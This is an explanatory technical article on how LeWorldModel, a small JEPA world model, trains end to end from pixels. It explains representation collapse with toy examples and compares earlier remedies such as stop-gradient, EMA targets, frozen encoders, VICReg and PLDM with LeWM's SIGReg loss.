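# How LeWorldModel trains a JEPA world model end to end without the usual safeguards against collapse

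## What is a JEPA world model, and why does it tend to collapse?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, here given an agent's actions. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) defines it causally, as a model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it and predicts the outcome. World models are mainly used for planning: a robot can use one to predict where many sequences of actions would lead, then carry out only the best. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target pose, the planner keeps the pushes whose predicted end state is closest to the goal.

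LeWorldModel, or LeWM, is a world model that learns directly from pixels. Lucas Maes, Quentin Le Lidec, Damien Scieur, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero published it in March 2026 in *LeWorldModel*. The paper lists their affiliations as Mila and the Université de Montréal, New York University, Samsung SAIL and Brown University. The model is small by current standards, with about 15 million parameters, and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

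It has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a vector of 192 numbers, the embedding. (The space of all possible embeddings is the latent space.) The predictor takes the embedding of the current image together with an action and forecasts the embedding of the next image:

z_t = enc(o_t)  and  ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

Here o_t is the image at time t, a_t is the action, and a hat marks a prediction. The encoder also turns the next image into an embedding. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. A model like this, which predicts the embedding of an observation instead of its pixels, is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

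### Why predict embeddings at all?

LeCun proposed the JEPA in 2022 because, he said, most of what a camera records is both unpredictable and irrelevant. The example in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) is a driver, who has to anticipate what the surrounding cars will do but doesn't need to know where each leaf on the roadside trees will be. A model that predicts pixels is penalized for getting any leaf wrong. Since the leaves could move in many ways, the single image with the lowest expected squared error is a blurry average of all the possibilities.

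A JEPA's encoder can omit the leaves from the embedding, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. The 2022 proposal also handled uncertainty by giving the predictor an extra variable that could take different values for different possible futures. LeWM's predictor has no such variable, so the encoder must drop any detail that the past and the action don't determine, or that detail will remain as prediction error.

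The leaves argument shows that an encoder that can discard information can make prediction easier. It doesn't justify abandoning generative models altogether, as LeCun now advises researchers to do. *UniJEPA* (2026), which introduces a later model of the same family, cites video-trained world models from Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 to Hafner and colleagues in 2023 that support prediction and control, and several of those learn by reconstructing images.

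This freedom to leave out details also makes collapse possible. An encoder that can leave out the leaves can also leave out the road and the cars, and each omission can lower the prediction loss further.

### Why prediction alone fails

In the extreme case, the encoder omits everything that distinguishes one image from another and returns the same vector c for all of them. If the predictor also returns its input unchanged whatever the action, the predicted and actual next embeddings are both c, and the loss is zero on any dataset. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) presents this argument for prediction conditioned on actions and notes that planning requires telling states apart, which a constant embedding makes impossible. Every plan then ends at distance zero from the goal, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

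Proposition 4.5 of *SJEPA* (2026) shows that the collapsed solution is a global minimum if the encoder can express a constant function and the predictor can map that constant to itself. The prediction error is then zero, and a squared distance cannot be lower. Practically any neural network meets these conditions, since setting the last layer's weights to zero makes the output constant.

A bad minimum matters only if training can reach it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, can head toward one, and a world described by a single number is enough to show this.

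Let the state x be a draw from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The next state is

x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) · ε

where ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the present carries over. The square root keeps the variance of x′ at 1, so the world itself neither grows nor shrinks. The encoder multiplies the state by a weight w, giving z = wx and z′ = wx′. The predictor multiplies the embedding by a number a. The expected loss is

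E(z′ − az)² = w² · [(1 − ρ²) + (a − ρ)²]

The best predictor is a = ρ, which removes the second term in the bracket and leaves a loss of w²(1 − ρ²). No predictor can do better, because 1 − ρ² is the variance of the noise. But w is trainable too. With ρ = 0.9, the loss is 0.19 at w = 1, 0.0475 at w = 0.5, 0.0019 at w = 0.1, and 0 at w = 0.

Gradient descent shrinks w toward zero. The derivative with respect to w is 0.38w, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each step multiplies w by 0.962. After 100 steps from w = 1, w is about 0.02 and the loss is about 0.00008. The predictor has learned nothing, since it had the right value of a from the start, and the error is still 19% of the embedding's variance, as it was at the beginning. On a training curve, though, the falling loss would look like excellent progress.

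Collapse happens because the encoder produces both the inputs and the targets, and training adjusts it through both. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes linear encoders with many dimensions more fully. There, too, the representation starts to collapse when training changes the encoder through the target. It also starts to collapse when the predictor is no longer kept at its optimum.

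In the toy example, shrinking alone destroys no information. As long as w is not exactly zero, dividing z by w recovers x, and a planner that only ranks plans by their distance to the goal would rank them the same way at any scale. The example doesn't show whether collapse in a real model is also just a harmless change of units.

Low prediction error does not guarantee that a world model is useful for planning. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) includes runs of LeWM without SIGReg, the second term of its loss, which pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution. Across four control tasks, the prediction error fell to about two millionths, more than four orders of magnitude below that of healthy models. Planning success was 2%, 40%, 18% and 48%, against 92%, 88%, 55.6% and 74% with SIGReg. Most of these figures come from a single seed and 50 episodes, and the comparison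 is not paired, so the smaller gaps deserve some caution, but the drop from 92% to 2% is large enough to be convincing even with so few episodes.

Success rates of 40% and 48% are odd, though, for models whose embeddings supposedly carry no information about their surroundings. Many episodes of those tasks may be easy enough to solve by nearly random motion, or a little information may survive in the tiny differences between embeddings. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. *LeWAM* (2026) tested Push-T more directly with linear probes, which are simple linear formulas fitted to predict quantities such as the block's position from the embedding. Without SIGReg, every reported probe of LeWM had an R² of 0.00, meaning that it explained none of the variation. A linear probe can compensate for a change of scale, so the collapse on Push-T was worse than shrinkage of the embeddings.

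Collapse also happens outside tasks with robots and blocks. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) introduced SIGReg for learning from images in *LeJEPA*, and *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) applied their method to time series. With the weight of SIGReg set to zero, the standard deviation of the embeddings rounded to 0.000, and mean classification accuracy was 31.26%. An untrained encoder with random weights reached 54.11%.

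### Complete and dimensional collapse

Collapse is complete when all inputs get nearly the same embedding. In a milder form, called dimensional collapse, embeddings still differ but fill only a low-dimensional part of the space. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) described dimensional collapse as an overlooked pattern and connected it with strong correlations between the embedding's coordinates.

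A small extension of the one-number world shows where those correlations come from. The world now has two independent numbers, x₁ with ρ = 0.9 and x₂ with ρ = 0.5, and the embedding has two coordinates, each forced to have variance 1 so that it cannot shrink. An encoder that stores one number in each coordinate has a loss of 0.19 + 0.75 = 0.94, while an encoder that copies x₁ into both has a loss of 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. Training therefore favors the second encoder, which meets the variance requirement but discards x₂. If x₂ is the position of the block that the planner is supposed to move, the planner has no information about where the block is.

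Checking each coordinate separately would never reveal this. The standard diagnosis, which Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, explain clearly, is to compute the covariance matrix of a large set of embeddings,

C = (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)(z_i − z̄)ᵀ

where z̄ is the mean embedding, and to look at its singular values. Each one measures how much the embeddings vary along one direction of the space, and a value of zero marks a direction along which they don't vary at all. For the encoder that copies x₁ twice, the values are 2 and 0. Complete collapse makes all of them zero.

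Jing and colleagues applied this to SimCLR, a method for learning from images that pulls together the embeddings of two distorted versions of the same picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. After 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, some of the 128 singular values had dropped to zero, which is surprising for a method that explicitly pushes embeddings apart. They traced this to two causes. One is distortion that varies more than the data along some direction. The other is that the smallest singular values of the weights grow much more slowly than the rest, so training drifts towards low-rank solutions. This happens even in a purely linear network, once it has two layers. A method can therefore keep different inputs at different points and still leave some dimensions of the embedding space unused.

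Dimensional collapse is also harder to judge than complete collapse. A constant embedding is always wrong, but one that varies along few directions might be a fair description of a dot moving in a plane, because the dot has only two coordinates.

### What labels and pixels were doing

Older ways of training an encoder mostly avoid complete collapse because their targets come from outside the encoder. Balestriero and LeCun make this point about the two main methods. In supervised learning, people supply the labels, and a classifier given a constant embedding can't tell the classes apart. With ten equally common classes, the best it can do is give each a probability of 10%, so its cross-entropy loss can't fall below ln 10, about 2.3.

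Reconstruction works in a similar way. A second network, the decoder, has to rebuild the image from the embedding, and from a constant embedding it can only ever produce one picture. In the one-number world, a decoder that multiplies z by v has an expected error of (1 − vw)². At w = 0 that is 1, the full variance of x, while for any other w the choice v = 1/w brings it to 0. Collapse goes from being free to being the worst place to end up with a well-trained decoder. (A tiny w is still fine, provided v is large. Reconstruction protects the information in the embedding and is indifferent to its scale.)

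Predicting the future image directly from the past one is also safe from collapse, because the target is a recorded image that training cannot alter. But such a model cannot represent several possible outcomes, according to *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on LeCun's proposal.

JEPAs deliberately give up both protections, labels and reconstruction. Labels take human work, and a log of camera frames and motor commands doesn't include any. They also give only partial protection, because a classifier can work even if all images of a class share one embedding, while a planner needs the differences within the class. Reconstruction needs no labels, but a squared error over pixels counts every pixel equally. A patch of moving foliage can therefore outweigh a small block that matters to the task, and the encoder has to allocate its 192 numbers accordingly.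 Some designs accept this drawback. A reconstruction loss is one of three remedies for collapse in *Latent Representation Prediction Networks*, for example, but LeWM trains without one.

Something else then has to keep the embeddings apart while leaving them predictable. An encoder that assigns each image its own random Gaussian vector fills the embedding space, but its embeddings can't be predicted. The error is 1 per coordinate, compared with 0.19 for an encoder that represents the state of the one-number world at the same variance. Meta AI's summary of the 2022 proposal already included both requirements, that representations be as informative as possible about their inputs and as predictable as possible from one another. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which modifies LeWM's regularizer, describes this tension as a trade-off in which too little constraint leads to collapse and too much suppresses the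 richness of what the model learns.

So any remedy has to keep the embeddings spread out without making them unpredictable. Spreading them out doesn't guarantee a useful model. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* found that every positive SIGReg weight it tested prevented collapse and raised mean classification accuracy to around 60%, above that of the untrained encoder. But the same encoders did worse than the untrained one on all five forecasting datasets.

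## How did earlier JEPA models avoid collapse, and at what cost?

In the one-number world, the encoder's weight shrank because training could lower the loss by changing the target. Researchers before LeWM addressed this by blocking the gradient through the target, by freezing the encoder, or by training the whole model with added loss terms that rise when the embeddings collapse. PLDM, LeWM's closest predecessor, used the last approach and already trained a world model end to end.

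### Blocking the gradient through the target

A stop-gradient treats one side of a loss as a constant. The encoder still computes the target embedding, but its update is calculated as if changing the encoder would not change the target.

To see what this removes, give the target in the one-number world its own weight ξ. The expected loss becomes

E(awx − ξx′)² = a²w² − 2ρawξ + ξ²

In ordinary training ξ is w, and the slope of the loss with respect to w has two parts. The prediction side contributes 2aw(a − ρ), which is zero once the predictor reaches its best value, a = ρ. The target side contributes 2w(1 − ρa), which is then 0.38w for ρ = 0.9, so the entire pull toward zero comes through the target. A stop-gradient removes the target's contribution, so w stays where it is.

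This only works with a predictor. The next state is on average 0.9 times the present one, and the predictor scales the embedding down by that factor. Without a predictor, a equals 1, the prediction side contributes 2w(1 − ρ), or 0.2w, and the encoder scales the embedding down instead.

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, used both ingredients in BYOL, a method for learning from images. BYOL makes two distorted versions of a picture. An online network embeds one version and predicts the embedding that a second network, the target network, gives the other. Gradient descent changes only the online weights θ. After each step, the target weights ξ follow as an exponential moving average, or EMA:

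ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

The decay rate τ started at 0.996 and rose to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target network moves 0.4% of the way toward the online network at each step, so it would take about 173 steps to close half the gap between them.

The idea came from an experiment by Grill and colleagues. A linear classifier using embeddings from a network with random weights identified the correct ImageNet class, out of 1,000, only 1.4% of the time. They then trained a second network to predict the first one's embeddings, and a linear classifier using the second network's embeddings reached 18.8%. If predicting a bad representation yields a better one, it makes sense to use the better one as the next target and repeat, which the EMA does continuously.

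Accuracy depended heavily on how quickly the target network changed. With a decay rate τ of 0.99, accuracy was 72.5% after 300 epochs, and it stayed above 68% for rates from 0.9 to 0.999. At τ = 0, where the target network is the current online network behind a stop-gradient, accuracy fell to 0.3%. Removing the predictor but keeping the moving average gave 0.2%.

A stop-gradient can prevent collapse without a moving average, although the 0.3% result seemed to show otherwise. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a method called SimSiam with no moving average and got 67.7% accuracy. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value, the embeddings became constant, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, which is chance.

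The two results conflict less than they appear to. Grill and colleagues could also drop the moving average without collapse if they kept the predictor close to its optimum. Raising the predictor's learning rate gave 66.5%, and solving for the best linear predictor on every batch gave 52.5%. So the slow target probably helps mainly by giving the predictor time to keep up. This fits the toy example, where the prediction side is harmless only at a = ρ, and it fits the earlier finding for linear encoders that collapse begins when the predictor falls behind. (The toy doesn't cover everything. BYOL and SimSiam rescale their embeddings to length 1, so collapse there means that all embeddings point the same way, not that they shrink.)

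### A procedure without an objective

Grill and colleagues suspected that BYOL's training does not minimize any loss. Ponce, Terver and colleagues proved this in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) for both the stop-gradient and EMA procedures, assuming a squared error and smooth networks that end in a linear layer. The result holds "in general", meaning it can fail for specially constructed data.

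In the one-number world, training with a stop-gradient follows the slopes 2aw(a − ρ) for w and 2w²(a − ρ) for a. If both were slopes of a single function, differentiating the first by a would give the same result as differentiating the second by w. The results are 2w(2a − ρ) and 4w(a − ρ), which differ by 2ρw, so no single function has both slopes unless w or ρ is zero.

A procedure that doesn't minimize a loss need not end up at the loss's collapsed minimum, but nothing guarantees that it ends up anywhere better. In the one-number world, the model collapses despite the stop-gradient if training starts at w = 1 with a predictor that is too large, a = 1.5. For small steps, w² − a² stays constant at −1.25, so w goes to zero while a is still about 1.12.

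Ponce and colleagues saw the same thing in 10,000 simulated runs with linear networks, one-dimensional inputs and random starting points. Every run converged. With EMA, 92.8% of them reached a solution that was not collapsed, and with a stop-gradient alone, 82.0% did. The rest went to zero. They proved that a linear encoder always goes to zero without EMA or a stop-gradient, and that the solutions are in general stable, so a run that starts close enough to a good one will stay close to it.

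Their formula for one-dimensional inputs implies that weight decay, a small penalty κ that practitioners usually add on the size of the weights, can cause dimensional collapse. With this penalty, an input with variance 1 has an uncollapsed solution only if ρ² ≥ 4κ. In the world with two independent numbers, suppose the model stores each number in its own coordinate. At κ = 0.1, the predictable x₁ (ρ = 0.9) can keep a weight of about 0.77, but the only solution for x₂ (ρ = 0.5) is zero, so the model loses the less predictable number. At κ = 0.06, both can keep nonzero weights.

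For nonlinear networks, the proof shows that a run that converges has in general not collapsed. It is doubtful that real runs converge. Ponce and colleagues trained on video for 300,000 steps with the code of V-JEPA, an EMA-based model, and the weights never settled with either a stop-gradient or EMA. With the stop-gradient, the loss reached its lowest value early. Classification accuracy meanwhile rose, then later fell with the stop-gradient and leveled off with EMA. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to training in practice, and the loss curve is a poor guide to whether the model is improving, so anyone training such a model has to test the embeddings on another task.

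### From masked images to video

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) still built on this recipe. Its model, I-JEPA, predicts missing parts of an image instead of using BYOL's distorted copies. The target encoder embeds the whole image, and typically four blocks of its output serve as targets. The context encoder receives one large block of the image, minus any overlap with the targets. The predictor receives the context embeddings and the positions of the missing patches, and the loss is the squared distance between its predictions and the target embeddings. Gradients update the predictor and the context encoder, while the target encoder's weights are an EMA of the context encoder's.

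According to the same paper, the moving average was essential for I-JEPA. SimSiam's result was different, but SimSiam used a convolutional network, while I-JEPA used a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

V-JEPA, from *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024), extended the idea to video by hiding blocks that span both space and time. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) writes its loss as

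‖p(f_θ(V_C)) − f_ξ(V̄_C)‖₁

where V_C is the visible part of the video, V̄_C the hidden part, p the predictor, and ξ the EMA of θ. The subscript 1 means that the loss adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. If V_C is the beginning of a clip, the loss becomes an error in predicting its future. Even so, V-JEPA isn't a world model in the sense used here, because it has no input for actions.

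EMA targets remained in use partly because there was no good alternative at this scale. As late as 2025, Ponce and colleagues noted that methods with explicit regularizers had not yet succeeded at learning to classify actions in video. *STST-JEPA* (2026), a model for brain-wave recordings, still uses EMA targets, but it keeps a slow copy of only its shallow first stage, not the deep encoder. The copy is smaller, but the method still needs a second set of weights and a schedule for updating them.

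### Freezing the encoder

A more drastic remedy is to stop training the encoder, which makes collapse impossible because the targets can't change. In the one-number world, this fixes w and leaves only a to learn, so training can't reduce the loss below w²(1 − ρ²).

DINO-WM, a world model by Zhou and colleagues, works this way. It takes its embeddings from DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had pretrained on 142 million images. *LeWorldModel* describes DINO-WM's loss as only the squared distance between the predicted and actual next embeddings. That same loss leads to collapse when the encoder is trained along with the predictor.

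*V-JEPA 2* (2025) combines freezing with EMA. The encoder first learns from video with EMA targets. The researchers then freeze it and train a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on past frames, actions and the state of a robot's gripper. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) reports that the first stage used over one million hours of internet video and the second used less than 62 hours of robot video. The resulting model could plan for real robot arms without training on the specific task. This is a strong argument for freezing, because robot data is much scarcer than ordinary video.

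Freezing the encoder shifts the collapse problem to pretraining. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from EMA targets, and Ponce and colleagues list DINOv2 among the models that rely on a stop-gradient or EMA.

The drawback of freezing the encoder is that its representation cannot adapt. A JEPA's main attraction was that its encoder could leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves. If a frozen encoder records those details, it will keep doing so, and they will add to the prediction error unless the predictor can forecast them. More robot data also cannot restore information that the task needs but the encoder omits. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that the abilities of its action-conditioned model depend on what the pretrained representation captures.

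How much this hurts depends on the task. *LeWorldModel* reports that in Two-Room, a simple navigation task, linear probes on DINO-WM's features recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.824, against 0.996 for both LeWM and PLDM. Nonlinear probes raised DINO-WM's correlation to 0.999, so its features did contain the position, but in a form that was harder for a linear probe to read. DINO-WM did better on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the correlation for the arm's joint velocity was 0.763, against about 0.1 for LeWM and PLDM, which train their own encoders. Part of that gap may arise because DINO-WM represents an image with roughly 200 times as many tokens as LeWM. But the gap does suggest that an encoder trained from scratch on one small dataset can miss things that a general-purpose encoder has learned from other data.

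### Penalizing collapse in the loss

The remaining approach lets gradients flow through the whole model and changes the loss so that collapse is no longer its minimum. The best-known example is VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization), which Bardes, Ponce and LeCun proposed in 2021 for learning from images. It adds two penalties to the loss that pulls embeddings together.

The variance penalty works on each coordinate of the embedding separately:

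L_var = (1/D) Σ_j max(0, γ − √(Var(z_j) + ε))

D is the number of coordinates, Var(z_j) is the variance of coordinate j across the batch, γ is the desired standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents numerical instability in the square root when the variance is near zero. The term penalizes a coordinate only when its standard deviation is below γ.

In the one-number world with γ = 1, and ignoring ε, the total loss for w between 0 and 1 is 0.19w² + α(1 − w), where α is the weight of the penalty. At w = 0 the slope is −α, so any positive α pushes the encoder away from complete collapse. The loss is lowest at w = 1 if α is at least 0.38, but near w = 0.26 if α is 0.1.

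The covariance penalty deals with the encoder that copies x₁ into both coordinates, which satisfies the variance penalty perfectly. It adds up the squared entries of the covariance matrix C away from the diagonal:

L_cov = (1/D) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

Its weight, β, matters even more. If both coordinates are held at variance 1 and have correlation c, the best attainable prediction loss is 0.94 − 0.56c, which gives 0.94 for separate coordinates and 0.38 for copies, as before. The penalty adds βc². For β up to 0.28, the total loss is lowest at c = 1, and the encoder still discards x₂. Above that, the total loss is lowest at c = 0.28/β, so the encoder keeps both x₁ and x₂ but leaves its coordinates partly correlated. The penalty therefore prevents dimensional collapse only if β is large enough relative to how much easier x₁ is to predict than x₂, which nobody knows before training.

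### Models that remember only the background

Even with well-chosen weights, these penalties have a major weakness, which *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) showed with very simple videos. A dot moves around a square, and the action at each step specifies how far it moves. The background is noisy and differs from one video to the next but stays fixed within each video.

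An encoder can get a perfect score here by copying only some of the background noise into the embedding, with a predictor that returns its input unchanged. The prediction loss is zero because the background doesn't change. The variance penalty is zero because backgrounds differ across the batch, and the covariance penalty is zero because the noise values are independent. This isn't collapse in either of the senses defined earlier, because the embeddings spread out in every direction, but they contain no information about the dot.

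The experimental results fit this argument. JEPAs trained with VICReg or SimCLR's contrastive loss failed to represent the dot when the background was fixed, but did well when the background changed at every frame. They failed even though the researchers tried 100 random settings for each level and type of noise before running the best with three seeds. Reconstruction handled fixed noise well unless the noise was much brighter than the dot.

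A second dataset has three dots: one that the actions control, one that moves unpredictably, and one that stays still within each video. The table gives a linear probe's error in predicting each dot's position within a square with sides of length 1.

| Method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
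| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the center | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The VICReg model located the controlled dot less accurately than an untrained network did, even though that dot is not hard to predict. Its next position follows from its current position and the action, so an encoder that included it could also have had a prediction loss near zero. But encoding the stationary dot already satisfies every term of the loss, so including the controlled dot would not lower the loss further.

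The paper suggests that a model trained on dashcam videos might similarly track the clouds and ignore the traffic, but this was a guess from toy data. Levy (2026) later argued in *Predictive Closure* that what a JEPA keeps depends on how features relate to each other as well as on how predictable each one is. A traffic light is hard to predict, but its color helps predict whether the cars will stop, so an encoder may retain it. In controlled experiments, unpredictable features became better represented when they helped predict others. A fixed background remains a problem on this account, because the controlled dot doesn't help predict it.

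### PLDM's seven terms

The obvious fix is to penalize embeddings that don't change over time. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, did this in PLDM, which stands for planning with a latent dynamics model. They start from VICReg, cite the 2022 result as their reason for also measuring variance across time, and add inverse dynamics, in which a small network has to predict the action from the embeddings before and after it. In the form that *LeWorldModel* gives, the full loss is

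L = L_pred + αL_var + βL_cov + γL_time-sim + ζL_time-var + νL_time-cov + μL_IDM

(γ is now a weight, and the desired standard deviation is 1.)

| Term | What it measures | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² | Embeddings that the predictor can't forecast |
| Variance | max(0, 1 − standard deviation across the batch), per coordinate | Complete collapse |
| Covariance | Off-diagonal covariances across the batch | Coordinates that duplicate each other |
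| Temporal similarity | ‖z_t − z_{t+1}‖² | Embeddings that jump around between frames |
| Temporal variance | max(0, 1 − standard deviation over time), per coordinate | Coordinates that stay constant within a trajectory |
| Temporal covariance | Off-diagonal covariances over time | Coordinates that move in lockstep within a trajectory |
| Inverse dynamics | ‖â_t − a_t‖², where â_t is the predicted action | Embeddings that omit the effects of actions |

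Five of these terms are zero for the encoder that copies the fixed background. The temporal variance term is at its maximum of 1 because no coordinate changes during a trajectory, and the inverse dynamics error is as large as the variance of the actions because the embeddings contain no information about them. Preventing this failure therefore depends entirely on these two terms and their weights.

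Inverse dynamics alone was not enough. In the experiment with three dots, it recovered the controlled dot almost as well as reconstruction did, but located the stationary dot no better than an untrained network. A model trained only that way would encode the position of the robot's hand but might not encode where the walls are.

Temporal similarity rewards embeddings for staying close together, while temporal variance rewards them for spreading out. An embedding can do both by drifting steadily. A coordinate that moves in a straight line over 16 steps with a standard deviation of 1 changes by about 0.2 per step, for a similarity penalty of about 0.04. One that flips between +1 and −1 has the same standard deviation but a penalty of 4 per step. The balance still depends on how the two terms are weighted, because a coordinate that never moves has no similarity penalty.

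The published versions of the loss differ slightly. Sobal and colleagues list six terms, without temporal covariance. They also square the off-diagonal covariances, while the formula in *LeWorldModel* doesn't. Without the square, a negative covariance would lower the loss, and training would favor negatively correlated coordinates over uncorrelated ones.

PLDM worked, at least for navigation. Sobal and colleagues compared it with five methods that learn a policy directly, without a model of the world. After training on only five maze layouts, PLDM was the only one to succeed reliably in new mazes. With plentiful, good data from a single environment, it did worse than the other methods, reaching the goal in 79.6% of trials compared with their 86% to 100%.

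The drawback is that PLDM's loss has several weights to tune. For the mazes, the variance weight was 35 or 54.5, depending on how many layouts the training data covered. For Two-Room, it ranged from 2.2 to 5.5 across datasets that differed only in size, trajectory length or quality, though several of these datasets shared the same weights. Overall, the covariance weight ranged from 6.5 to 15.5 and the inverse dynamics weight from 0.5 to 5.4, and the learning rate changed as well. The researchers don't report results with one set of weights throughout, so it's unclear how much of this tuning PLDM needed. When *LeWorldModel* tuned PLDM as a baseline on Push-T, the best setting had a weight of zero for both temporal covariance and inverse dynamics, so not every term is needed in every environment.

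PLDM has no EMA target encoder, stop-gradient or pretrained encoder. Its encoder and predictor learn together from pixels, as those of the 2022 VICReg model did on moving dots. LeWM was therefore not the first JEPA world model to train end to end, and *LeWorldModel* describes PLDM as an existing end-to-end method. The paper claims to improve on PLDM by training stably with a simpler loss, which replaces PLDM's six extra terms with SIGReg and their six weights with one, λ.

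## What happens in one LeWorldModel training step?

In one training step, LeWM turns a batch of short video clips into embeddings, predicts later embeddings in each clip from earlier ones, and adjusts every weight in the model to lower a single loss. The clips come from existing recordings of frames and actions, with no rewards or task labels. The recorded behavior can be expert or exploratory, as long as it covers the environment well enough.

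### From pixels to embeddings

A batch contains 128 clips of four frames. LeWM keeps only every fifth frame of a recording and pairs it with the block of five actions that follows, so a clip spans 20 time steps. On Push-T, an action is two numbers, so each block contains ten numbers.

| Data | Shape | What the dimensions are |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 128 × 4 × 3 × 224 × 224 | Clips, frames, color channels, height, width |
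| Actions (Push-T) | 128 × 4 × 10 | Clips, blocks, numbers per block |
| Embeddings | 128 × 4 × 192 | Clips, frames, coordinates |
| Predictions with a matching frame | 128 × 3 × 192 | Clips, predicted frames, coordinates |

The encoder is a "tiny" Vision Transformer with about 5 million parameters. It cuts a frame into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and represents each patch by a vector of 192 numbers. It also adds a vector that belongs to no patch, called the CLS token. In each of the encoder's 12 layers, an operation called attention passes information between the vectors. After the last layer, the encoder keeps only the CLS token, and a small network called the projector turns it into the embedding, which represents the frame's 150,528 numbers with 192.

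The encoder processes each frame separately, so one embedding can't directly record how fast the block is moving. The predictor has to infer its speed by comparing frames. It receives up to three frames of history on Push-T and the robot-arm cube task, but only one on Two-Room.

### Predicting the next embedding

The predictor is another transformer, with six layers and about 10 million parameters. On Push-T it predicts the second frame's embedding from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three, using the matching actions each time.

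The predictor does all this in one pass, with a causal mask that stops each position from using later frames. Without the mask, the predictor could copy the next embedding straight from its input, and the loss would fall without the model learning any dynamics. jepa.cpp's *LeWorldModel Push-T*, a conversion of the released model that runs on an ordinary processor, includes a test of the mask in which changing one time step leaves every earlier prediction bit-for-bit identical.

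During training, the predictor always starts from real embeddings, a practice called teacher forcing. Planning is harder because the predictor has to build on its own outputs for several steps, so errors accumulate.

The actions enter through adaptive layer normalization. Ordinary layer normalization (LN) shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adaptive version then stretches and shifts the result by amounts calculated from the action. In the variant that LeWM uses, AdaLN-zero, each part of a layer updates a vector h as follows:

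h ← h + g(a) · F((1 + s(a)) · LN(h) + b(a))

F is the attention step or the small network after it, and s, b and g are functions of the action. All three start at zero, so at first the layers leave h unchanged and the action has no effect. According to *LeWorldModel*, this keeps training stable because the actions' influence grows gradually. Starting at zero doesn't protect against collapse, because the collapsed predictor ignores actions too.

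A second projector, with the same design as the encoder's, produces the final prediction. (The conversion's 18 million parameters, against the paper's 15 million, are probably no contradiction. The two projectors have about 1.6 million between them, and rounding can explain the rest.)

### The loss, step by step

The full loss has two terms:

L = L_pred + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Z stands for all the embeddings in the batch. The paper's pseudocode encodes every frame, then runs the predictor on the embeddings and actions. It takes the mean squared difference between the first three predictions and the embeddings of frames two to four. The fourth prediction has no frame to match, so the code drops it.

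For SIGReg, the code groups the embeddings by their position in the clip, which gives four groups of 128. SIGReg measures how far each group is from an isotropic Gaussian, and the code averages the four results. This term uses only the encoder's embeddings, not the predictions.

Each group contains one frame from every clip, so SIGReg applies separately at each time step. It spreads out embeddings from different clips but doesn't require embeddings within a clip to differ. PLDM had a temporal variance term for that purpose, which LeWM does not replace. An encoder that encodes only each clip's fixed background could therefore get a low loss if the backgrounds vary enough between clips.

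*LeWorldModel* suggests that applying SIGReg separately at each time step, rather than across time, also has a benefit. On Push-T, the embeddings of successive frames followed increasingly straight paths as training went on, straighter than PLDM's, even though only PLDM has a term that rewards smooth movement. The paper attributes the straightening to this use of SIGReg, but that remains a hypothesis because the paper includes no run with SIGReg applied across time.

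After the loss is computed, the AdamW optimizer updates the encoder, the predictor and both projectors together. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWM that compares its settings with the original code, lists a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than 1.0.

### A gradient through both sides

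For a single coordinate, the prediction loss is (ẑ − z)². Its slope is 2(ẑ − z) with respect to the prediction and −2(ẑ − z) with respect to the target. If the prediction is 0.5 and the target is 0.9, the slopes are −0.8 and +0.8, so gradient descent pushes the prediction up and the target down equally. A stop-gradient on the target would set the target's slope to zero. The reproduction confirms that LeWM's code backpropagates both slopes.

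In each four-frame clip, the first frame is only an input, the fourth is only a target, and the two in between are both. With a stop-gradient on the targets, the fourth frame would train the encoder only through SIGReg.

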